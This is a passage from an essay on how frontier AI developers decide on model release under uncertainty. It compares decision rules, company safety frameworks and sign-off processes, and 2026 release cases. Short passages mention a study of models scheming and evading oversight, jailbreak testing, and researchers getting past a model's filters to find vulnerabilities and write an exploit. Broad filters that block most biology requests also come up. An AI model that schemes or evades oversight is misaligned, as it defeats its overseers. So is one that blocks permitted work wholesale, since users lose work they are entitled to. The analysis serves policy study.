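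If the chance of failure is between 1 and 20 per cent, the worst expected values are −12 for full release, 0.8 for limited release and 0 for holding. The rule narrowly favours limited release.

Critics can point out that the answer depends on who chose the range, and in this example only its upper end matters. If the range ran up to 25 per cent, the worst expected value of limited release would be −0.5 and the developer should hold. If it stopped at 4 per cent, full release would be the best choice. A company that wants to release therefore has a reason to report a narrow range.

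Relying on the upper end of the range can be a strength if the range comes from evidence, because the developer then gets credit for tests that lower it, much as under a ruling-out policy. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes a hybrid rule that also takes the lower end into account. It minimises the highest average regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best option in each case. Over the range from 1 to 20 per cent, the highest average regrets are 20 for full release, 7.2 for limited release and 9.9 for holding. Limited release wins by a wider margin than under the previous rule because this one also counts what would be lost by holding if the safeguards were probably sound.

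### Maximin and minimax regret

A developer that can't defend even a range of probabilities can use rules that need only a list of possible outcomes. Under maximin, it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −100, −20 and 0, so it would hold.

The maximin rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who called it minimax because he stated it in terms of losses. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) built on the theory of games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Preparing for the worst makes sense against such an opponent, but nature is not an opponent. The assumption of an opponent fits AI misuse somewhat better, since attackers look for the weakest point. However, they can only exploit flaws that exist, and their hostility doesn't make a flaw more likely to exist.

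The most common objection to maximin is that it can forbid everything worth doing. It would favour holding in this example even if the chance of failure were one in a billion. A defender can reply that the rule applies only when the probabilities are unknown, and that the list should leave out far-fetched outcomes. But then the decision depends mostly on which outcomes count as possible, and it is hard to draw that line in a principled way.

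Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give each possible state of the world a degree of membership from 0 to 1, rather than simply including or excluding it. These degrees are not probabilities and need not add up to one. The payoffs in each state are multiplied by its degree. This doesn't solve maximin's problem in the example. If failure has a degree of 0.3, the worst payoffs become −30, −6 and 0, and maximin still chooses to hold, as it would at any degree above zero. Dominitz and Manski also found that, in general, weighted maximin often violates conditions they think any reasonable rule should meet.

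Minimax regret fared better in their analysis. Savage proposed this rule in 1951. It looks at how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in the same circumstances:

| | Regret if safeguards hold | Regret if safeguards fail | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Limited release | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Holding | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Holding has the smallest maximum regret, so minimax regret agrees with maximin here. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the two rules are easy to confuse but make the same choice only in special cases. If a failed limited release caused a loss of 8 instead of 20, its highest regret would be 8, and minimax regret would favour it over holding. Maximin would still favour holding because it leaves out the benefits lost through caution, which regret includes.

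Researchers have begun to use the rule for AI policy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) looks for a safety commitment that a developer must set before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. It compares 13 sets of assumptions and measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe probability.

A weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the answer. In the version where a failed limited release loses 8, limited release has a maximum regret of 8 and holding has 10, so the rule picks limited release. If full release is taken off the list, holding's maximum regret falls to 6 while limited release's stays at 8, so the rule picks holding. Dominitz and Manski are not very troubled by this kind of inconsistency, because they want rules that improve actual decisions and don't regard consistency across hypothetical choices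 as a virtue in itself. That is a fair answer for a planner with a fixed set of options, but a weaker one for a company, which draws up its own list and could add an extravagant option to make holding look worse.

All of these rules also have trouble with dangers that nobody has listed. Dominitz and Manski add a residual state to cover them and suggest bounding how bad it could be instead of guessing its probability. For frontier AI, any bound short of a global catastrophe would be hard to defend.

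### The precautionary principle

In environmental policy, the precautionary principle addresses decisions where probabilities are unknown. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) distinguishes a weak form of the principle from a strong one. Under the weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to avoid precautions against serious harm, while under the strong form it is a reason to take them. The 1992 Rio Declaration comes close to the weak form, stating that a lack of full certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage.

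In a release decision, the weak form rules out the argument that a developer needs no extra protection because nobody has proved that the safeguards will fail. It doesn't determine which of the three options to choose. The strong form, if it requires banning anything that might cause serious harm, rules out both kinds of release.

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes the standard objection to the principle as a dilemma. The weak form is trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong form is incoherent, because precautions can also cause serious harm. For example, withholding a model might leave hospitals without a tool that would have found a security flaw before attackers did. If that harm is serious enough, the strong form forbids both releasing the model and withholding it, which leaves no option.

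The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the precautionary principle to a special case in which he would apply maximin. The decision-maker must know nothing about the probabilities, the precaution must be certain to prevent the catastrophe at minimal cost, and every alternative must risk a catastrophe. Steel objects that most decision rules lead to the same choice in such an easy case. Few frontier releases would meet these conditions, since holding a model back is expensive and can't prevent a catastrophe that a competitor's model might cause.

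Steel's own answer is proportionality. The version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out, and among the precautions that pass this test, the one that gives up less is better. Suppose a developer's version forbids any option that could lead to a loss of 50 or more. That rules out full release but allows limited release and holding. If the safeguards turn out to be sound, limited release gives up 4 compared with full release, and holding gives up 10, so the developer should choose limited release. This seems to escape the dilemma, but whoever set the limit at 50 rather than 15 largely determined the choice.

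Buchak proposes replacing the strong principle with a rule that gives extra weight to worse outcomes without ignoring better ones. In one version, the decision-maker squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so a known 3 per cent chance of failure gets a weight of about 5.9 per cent. This version favours limited release over full release (about 4.5 to 3.5), whereas expected value favours full release (6.7 to 5.2). Buchak accepts that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes. She argues that when a policy affects people whose attitudes are unknown, policymakers should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She made this argument about climate policy, but an AI developer that exposes the public to a risk is in a similar position.

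*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies two separate reasons for caution. One is that the probabilities are unclear, and the other is that bad outcomes deserve more weight even when the probabilities are clear. More testing can weaken the first reason but not the second.

### One record and three decisions

A developer might write in its system card that its best estimate of failure is 2 per cent and that anything from 1 to 20 per cent is reasonable. It could then defend any of the three decisions:

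| Rule | Full release | Limited release | Holding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 2% | 7.8 | 5.48 | 0 | Full release |
| Maxmin expected utility, 1–20% | −12 | 0.8 | 0 | Limited release |
| Maximin | −100 | −20 | 0 | Holding |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 100 | 20 | 10 | Holding |

A company that publishes its doubts about a model should also publish the rule it uses to decide on release, preferably before it has the test results. Otherwise it could decide first and then pick a rule that fits, and outsiders couldn't tell. It should publish the payoffs it assigns to each outcome at the same time, since changing one of them can reverse the decision as easily as changing the rule.

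In robust decision making, analysts test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them, by several measures. In the example, limited release has a positive expected value at every chance of failure from 1 to 20 per cent, while full release has a positive expected value only when that chance is below about 9 per cent. Planners use the method widely for climate and disaster risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes its suitability for frontier AI as largely untested. People using the method must also decide which futures are plausible and what counts as tolerable.

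### What it is worth to find out first

The rules so far assume that the developer must choose immediately. If it can wait and learn more, it also needs to know how much the information is worth. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives the usual definition for a risk-neutral decision-maker, which is the expected benefit of learning an outcome before choosing.

Suppose the chance of failure is 10 per cent. Full release then has an expected value of −1, limited release 3.4 and holding 0, so limited release is the best immediate choice. If the developer could first learn whether the safeguards hold, it would release in full when they do and hold when they don't, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. A delay that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 9 − 3.4 = 5.6. If each month of delay reduced the payoff by 1, it would be worth waiting at most five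 months for the answer.

Real tests are less conclusive. One might catch 70 per cent of failing safeguards and give a false alarm for 5 per cent of sound ones. A clean result would then lower the chance of failure to about 3.4 per cent, making full release the best choice. An alarm would raise the chance of failure to about 61 per cent, which favours holding. This test is worth about 2.15, but it would be worth about 0.33 if it caught only 30 per cent of failures.

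A test can be informative and still be worth nothing if no result would change the developer's decision. Suppose a test catches 20 per cent of failures and gives false alarms 10 per cent of the time. A clean result lowers the chance of failure from 10 to 9 per cent, and an alarm raises it to 18 per cent. Limited release is the best choice in either case.

Information tends to be worth most when the decision is close. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* cites a proof of this for certain simple choices between accepting and rejecting a project. In the example, too, perfect information is worth only 2 when the chance of failure is 2 per cent, but about 7.7 when it is 23 per cent, where limited release and holding are evenly matched.

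The figure of 5.6 assumes that the first choice is final. Suppose instead that the model runs only on the developer's servers, and that the developer would discover a failure and withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm had occurred. Releasing in full now would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and waiting to learn whether the model would fail could add at most 1. A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The developer should therefore be willing to wait longer before publishing weights than before opening a service it can shut down.

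Quasi-option value is environmental economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open. They developed the idea for decisions such as whether to clear a forest, which could destroy undiscovered species of unknown worth. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. Waiting can also do harm, as when damage from global warming builds up while governments study it. A developer considering a delayed release should count the benefits that users would lose and any protection that defenders would go without.

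Sometimes the only way to learn is to go ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field contains enough oil. When only development can produce the information, the case for some development gets stronger. They thought environmental harms were usually different, because scientists could study them without developing the site. AI safeguards fall between these cases, because testers can look for weaknesses before release but can't fully reproduce the variety of real users and attackers. A limited release can supply some of that evidence at lower risk, though a small group of vetted customers may reveal little about how criminals would behave.

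*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes a similar choice for firms adopting AI, which can deploy it, run a pilot or wait. It cautions that an option to act later is valuable only if the possible loss is bounded and there will be a real decision to make. By that standard, a limited release is a poor experiment if the developer intends to widen access whatever happens.

A good test is also worthless if the organisation cannot act on its results. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that an evaluation has value only if its result affects what gets repaired. In the deployment it studied, findings arrived every fortnight for five months, but the production system changed only three times. This suggests that the engineers lacked capacity for repairs more than they lacked information, although they may have just bundled their fixes into a few large updates.

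*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that developers specify, before they build an evaluation, which decisions depend on it. In the example, the developer could announce that it will release in full if the estimated chance of failure after testing is below 4.8 per cent, hold if it is above 23 per cent, and limit the release in between. If no plausible result would move the estimate across either threshold, the developer could skip the test and spend the money on a better one.

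## How much remaining risk is accepted, and who signs

Formal decision rules need a value for each possible outcome and an explicit way to handle doubt. Company policies mostly use a verbal standard instead, such as "sufficiently minimize", and name the people who decide whether a model meets it.

A policy takes uncertainty into account if greater uncertainty can change the decision even when the best estimate of the risk stays the same. If a policy only requires a company to mention uncertainty, the company can comply by noting the doubt in its report, whatever it then decides.

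### The written standards

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability can go to customers only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it doesn't quantify "sufficiently". Staff must write a Safeguards Report that assesses the residual risk and lists any "notable limitations" of the information. The Safety Advisory Group must be "confident" in the safeguards before it recommends release, so enough doubt should prevent a recommendation. But the group only advises the company's leaders, who can accept any residual risk, and the framework doesn't specify how confident they must be.

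This text dates from April 2025, when OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical capability. The doubt about Astra arose before that update was finished. According to Axios, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026.

The European Union's Code of Practice has the clearest requirement to account for uncertainty. Companies that sign it set criteria for acceptable risk and apply a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that didn't reveal everything the model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. Signatories commit to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included.

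Suppose a company's limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe incident per year, and its best estimate is 0.6 in 1,000. Without a margin, the model passes. If the company thinks its estimate could be too low by a factor of three, a matching margin lowers the limit for the best estimate to about 0.33 in 1,000, and the model fails. Better testing might show that the estimate could be too low by a factor of only 1.5. The limit for the best estimate would then rise to about 0.67 in 1,000, and the model would pass even though the best estimate had not changed. A margin therefore gives the company a reason to reduce its uncertainty. But the Code lets the company choose the size of the margin, so it can also pass by choosing a small one.

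OpenAI applies the Code through a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which also serves as its framework under California law. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI commits to including "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept residual risk. As an example, it says it has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, though this describes past practice and doesn't quite commit OpenAI to doing the same again. OpenAI also commits to recording why it finds a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. Recording those conditions is more useful than a general list of limitations because staff can use them to decide when to reopen the decision.

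Signatories of the Code commit to defining at least one tier of risk that the model has not reached. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's May text has almost exactly the same wording as the Critical threshold, which Astra met in September. To keep the commitment, OpenAI would have to add a higher tier after seeing what Astra could do.

Anthropic's test is whether the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". In each risk report, the company must say whether it believes they are and, if so, why. Anthropic also lists other required contents, including threat models, test results, safeguards and the remaining risk for each threat. The list doesn't mention uncertainty, so a report with only best estimates could meet the requirements on it. However, the company promises in general terms to be candid, and in practice it discusses doubts at length in its reports.

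Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 separates assessing residual risk from deciding whether to accept it. This is useful because a reader can agree with the estimate and still reject the decision. In the September 2025 version, a model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. The word "adequate" leaves that body to decide how much weight to give any doubt. DeepMind allows for uncertainty most clearly earlier in the process, through the margin built into its early-warning tests.

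Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta was to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of a set of catastrophic scenarios if the company could not reduce the risk. If a model gave significant help without enabling the whole scenario, Meta was to keep it internal until safeguards reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the first rule partly a test of marginal risk, because a model that only offers what a competitor's model already does would not uniquely enable anything. Meta declined to sign the EU Code in July 2025, so it never took on the Code's safety margin.

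| | Test for going ahead | How uncertainty enters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Staff must mention it, and advisers must be confident |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk is acceptable with a safety margin | The company must count it but chooses the margin |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Residual risk is within acceptable levels | Counted through "appropriate" margins |
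| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Benefits justify the risks | Not named among the required contents |
| Google DeepMind | A governance body accepts the residual risk | A margin in early-warning tests, then judgment |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model does not uniquely enable a catastrophe | Mostly left to judgment |

### Who signs at Anthropic

Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. They then seek internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders. In February 2026 the policy assigned this work to "separate internal reviewers". The current text calls for "comprehensive internal feedback" and no longer requires reviewers to be separate from the drafters.

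The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft with the feedback and make the final decision. They must then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who can appoint directors. The board and the trust can therefore read what the objectors wrote, but normally only after the two executives have signed.

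As an exception, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role is major. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so would probably decide whether the board's approval is needed. A company that rates the absolute risk as low also has little need to argue from marginal risk, so the ratings discussed earlier partly determine who has to sign.

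Other employees can object, but they can't block a decision. At least 200 of them must receive the unredacted report. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give it to all staff with regular clearance. The company said it made the change because it had grown and some of the material was sensitive. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. These channels suit complaints that someone skipped a required step. An employee who thinks the company followed every step but still underestimated the risk has a weaker claim, because the policy leaves that judgment to the decision-makers.

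### Who signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to renewable one-year terms. If members disagree, the chair decides for the group. The framework instructs the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This favours an extra filter over a delay when either would work.

The chief executive, or someone they choose, then makes the go or no-go decision. Leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", in the framework's words. This rule is sensible because a committee that could stop a release by failing to meet could also delay an urgent safety measure. It also means an unresolved doubt inside the group does not delay anything unless a leader wants it to.

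A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. These written powers are broader than those in Anthropic's policy, which requires the board to approve a report only in the marginal-risk case. But reversing a release after launch is much harder than refusing it beforehand, and a board that relies on management for information may not know of a reason to reverse it.

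The quality of this process depends on the staff who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute about these staff. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, shortly before the doubt about Astra arose, but OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. The framework describes the advisory group in detail but doesn't specify how many people must work on the assessments or where in the company they must sit, so it would not settle the dispute.

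### What outside reviewers and governments can do

Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI-research threshold. In November 2026 the company said it had met that threshold because of what it expected from future models. It is therefore unclear whether any current model counts, and so whether the next heavily redacted report needs a review. The trust can settle this by requesting a review, which it has had the power to do for any report since April. It must also approve the choice of reviewers.

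Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They comment on the evidence, the reasoning, the redactions and any disagreements they have, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential. Their timetable is a weakness. The report normally goes to the board and the trust after the executives have approved it. Anthropic shares it with reviewers within a week of that and asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board sees the report. Until then, a reviewer can embarrass the company or influence the next decision, as METR's criticism of the research-speed estimate may have done, but can't delay the current one.

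In its framework, OpenAI promises outside testing when it thinks a release needs it and such testing is "available and feasible". The company went further in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announcing that four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work on site to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. On-site assessors can learn about a doubt before it reaches a finished report, which is a large advantage over a reviewer who receives the final text.

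OpenAI is also considering a decision point before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would address a gap in release decisions, since a dangerous model can cause harm inside the company before anyone considers releasing it. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

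Governments have stronger powers, but they apply mostly after release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories of the Code also report to the Commission's AI Office on each model. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of the state's transparency law, a small sum for the companies concerned. Neither law makes a developer wait for official approval before release, so the company's own signature is still the last one required.

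### When every share of the risk is small

Suppose five developers each add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully call its own share small, and each would pass a limit of 0.5 points per developer. Together they add 1.5 points, three times that limit. (If the five risks are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a catastrophe is 1 − 0.997⁵, or about 1.49 per cent, so simple addition is close enough.)

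One response is to judge each developer as if everyone behaved the same way. Anthropic partly does this in its policy, where it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is limited. In its February 2026 risk report, it assessed both the risk its systems added to that from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. In the example, the first figure is 0.3 and the second is 1.5, so reporting only the first would leave out most of the risk.

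The marginal figure is still relevant to a developer deciding whether to stop alone. If one of the five stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.2 points. But suppose the developer considering a pause is more careful than the others and adds only 0.1 points, while the other four add 0.35 each. The total is again 1.5. If it stops and its customers move to the other four, the total falls only if the risk from each of them rises by less than 0.025 points. If each rises from 0.35 to 0.38, the pause increases the total slightly, to 1.52.

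Many arguments against a developer pausing alone are based on the idea that its customers would move to less careful competitors. This can be correct, but it depends heavily on estimates of how much more careful the developer is than its competitors and how many customers would leave for them. The developer has an interest in overestimating both. The reasoning also ignores the chance that a pause might persuade competitors to stop or help bring in regulation.

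The individual shares can even be zero. If an attacker could do the same harm with any of the five models, removing one changes nothing, so each developer can say its marginal risk is zero. The total is still 1.5 points, and only joint action can reduce it. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide to what one company can achieve alone, but it poorly measures whether the overall situation is acceptable.

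### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI added a marginal-risk clause to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

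Fortune (2025) described the change as allowing OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and reported that it split AI safety and security experts. The clause is narrower than that, since it concerns the level of safeguards and the model would still need some. But the condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's still allows a large reduction. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous attempts and the rival's stop 90. OpenAI could relax its own until they stop 95 and still be more protective, but successful attempts would rise from one to five per hundred.

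Those four extra successes may add little harm if attackers can easily use the rival's model, but they add more if that model is weaker, costs more or is hard to obtain. If a later entrant stops only 80, OpenAI could relax again, because the least careful developer sets the clause's floor.

The ordinary assessment also takes competitors into account, and the clause's conditions don't apply there. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, its listed considerations include the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it assesses from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their protections. The group could in principle find a safeguard sufficient partly because others offer something similar, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment. A reader of the system card would have trouble telling whether this had happened.

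### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

In May 2025 Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic ended it on 24 February 2026 and split its policy into plans it would carry out whatever other companies did and recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow if others did not.

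The company argues that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is an argument about collective action, because the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It corresponds to the case in the numerical example where a pause raises that total from 1.5 to 1.52. Careful developers that stop would also no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

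The old wording supports critics who regard the change as a broken promise. A commitment to act safely whatever others do is valuable precisely when others are not acting safely, and Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for dropping the commitment. Employees, customers and officials may also have trusted the company more because of the promise, and they can't withdraw that trust retroactively.

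Anthropic's defenders can point out that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the promise was never absolute. This answers the charge of deceit well, but it defends the timing less convincingly. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" and that it wanted to prepare for it. It withdrew the promise before anyone had tested it, so nobody learned whether a pause would have been as damaging or as useless as the company expected.

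Anthropic's policy still contains some conditional commitments. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

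Anthropic's old policy required more protection when the company could not rule out that a model was dangerous. But under the new conditions, the duty to delay does not apply if Anthropic can't tell how far ahead it is or how safe its competitors are. The company acknowledges that it will often lack this information. Since AI developers keep their most advanced work secret, the evidence will rarely be clear, and these commitments will probably bind Anthropic much less often than they appear to.

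Williams and Freund left open whether the update would do more good than harm, because that depended on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. They worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without doing enough to compensate. They also noted that the new risk reports, which are meant to make up for the lost commitment to pause, still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. Outsiders could at least have checked the commitment to pause by seeing whether Anthropic had stopped.

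### How the February report weighed benefits against risks

In its first report under the new policy, Anthropic rated its four main risks and concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it cited was that these activities kept the company in a position to do three kinds of potentially beneficial work: prioritising especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices practical for others to adopt, and informing the world about AI.

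In a report of more than a hundred pages, about four discuss the benefits, and less than one gives the overall risk assessment and the determination that the benefits justify the risks. The decision depends on comparing the risks with the benefits, but the earlier pages analyse only the risks. Length alone is a crude measure, since a short conclusion can rest on a long analysis.

Anthropic also left one of the recorded doubts out of the summary that its conclusion depended on. It rated the risk from new biological and chemical weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Immediately below the table of ratings, it summarised all the risks as low and moved to the cost-benefit test "with this in mind". Anthropic may well have considered the uncertainty. If the benefits are large enough, the release could pass the test even at the top of the plausible range of risk, and the company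 could have made that argument in a sentence.

A larger difficulty is that the benefit comes from the company's whole programme, while a release decision concerns one model at one time. Suppose keeping Anthropic at the frontier is worth 100 units to society. Releasing a model now carries an expected harm of 3, for a net value of 97. Waiting two months for more tests would lose 1 unit of benefit but cut the expected harm to 1, for a net value of 98. If the only test is whether benefits exceed risks, both options pass, so the test gives no reason to wait and could justify almost any release until the risk became enormous.

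The February report's finding that risks were low did not depend on a marginal argument, but the benefit does. Having Anthropic at the frontier is valuable mainly if the companies that would otherwise lead are less careful. People who doubt that those companies are less careful will find the 100 units of benefit far too high, and the report contains no figure they could dispute.

### What outsiders have found in the frameworks

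In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern this process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent.

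The most important gaps were nearly universal. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development, or look systematically for unknown risks. The scores measure the content of the policies, not the companies' behavior, and several of the policies have changed since. Outsiders had little with which to check the decisions of a low-scoring company, but those decisions were not necessarily bad.

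Discretionary wording causes much of that difficulty. OpenAI's safety margins must be "appropriate" and its safeguards must work "sufficiently", while Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause. Companies can use such wording to be cautious as well as lax. OpenAI, for example, used its discretion to restrict Astra before the tests were conclusive, which a rigid rule might not have required. But it is nearly impossible to show that a company has broken a promise to strongly consider something. This weakens the California law in particular, because it largely holds companies to the frameworks they write themselves.

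It can be unclear whether even a detailed safety argument affected a release decision. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models could get around oversight and whether they understood their own circumstances well enough to do so. The models did poorly, and the researchers used this to build a safety case that the models were very unlikely to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of their own. Outside reviewers of the safety case could not tell whether it had informed the release of Gemini 2.5. The paper appeared in May, after Google had made a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro public in March, but staff could have used the results before publishing them.

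The same gap exists at the other companies. OpenAI commits to recording its advisory group's decisions and reasoning internally and to publishing its own reasons for a release. Anthropic sends internal feedback to its board and trust. Neither policy requires the company to publish the objections or disclose whether its leaders overruled their advisers, so the public can't tell how often a doubt changed a signer's mind or was overruled. Companies could close part of the gap with little effort if their system cards listed the documents the signers had read, with dates, and stated whether any adviser had recommended against release.

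## Limited release, delay and correction

Few of the doubts that AI developers recorded in 2026 stopped a release outright. More often, the company released the model to fewer people, blocked some kinds of request or delayed the release by a few weeks. The value of these measures depends partly on whether the company can still change its decision after release.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to Fable 5

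In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, through Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards that could "reliably prevent misuse".

Limiting access also made the safety argument simpler. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) left out ways the model itself might cause harm through outside use, because so few outsiders had access to it. But Anthropic's own staff were already using the model heavily as an autonomous agent, and limiting customer access does not reduce the risks from that use.

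Anthropic used the next two months to build and test filters. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Total hours are therefore a poor measure of how hard people have tested a safeguard, since one skilled team may get further in days than many bounty hunters do in months.

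Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of biology questions related to weapons, but in June it wrote that it was "no longer certain" this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this.

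On 9 June Anthropic released the successor in two forms. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose filters sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber filters. Anthropic said it used the broad filter because it was uncertain about the narrow one, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a written doubt setting a term of release. OpenAI followed the same pattern three months later when it restricted GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions.

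### What the filters cost

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The rate could still be much higher for a small group of users. Suppose 2 per cent of sessions concern biology, and the filters reroute 90 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the rest. The overall rate would be about 4.7 per cent, consistent with Anthropic's report, but biologists would barely be able to use the model for their work.

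Anthropic said that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get past the filters, so in effect they block any request unless danger can be ruled out. Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them outright made this strict rule more tolerable. Anthropic later said that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the biology filter.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with AI research without telling users. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and the company quickly changed the restriction so that users would get a notice. Besides raising a question of honesty, a hidden filter is harder to correct, because people can't report a mistaken block if they don't know that a filter has acted.

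### The June suspension and what followed

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

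Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same material. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. This argument from marginal risk seems strong for that demonstration, because attackers gained nothing they couldn't already get. It is less reassuring about the filter, which someone got around within days of the launch.

Public access returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Over the next two months Anthropic loosened its filters again:

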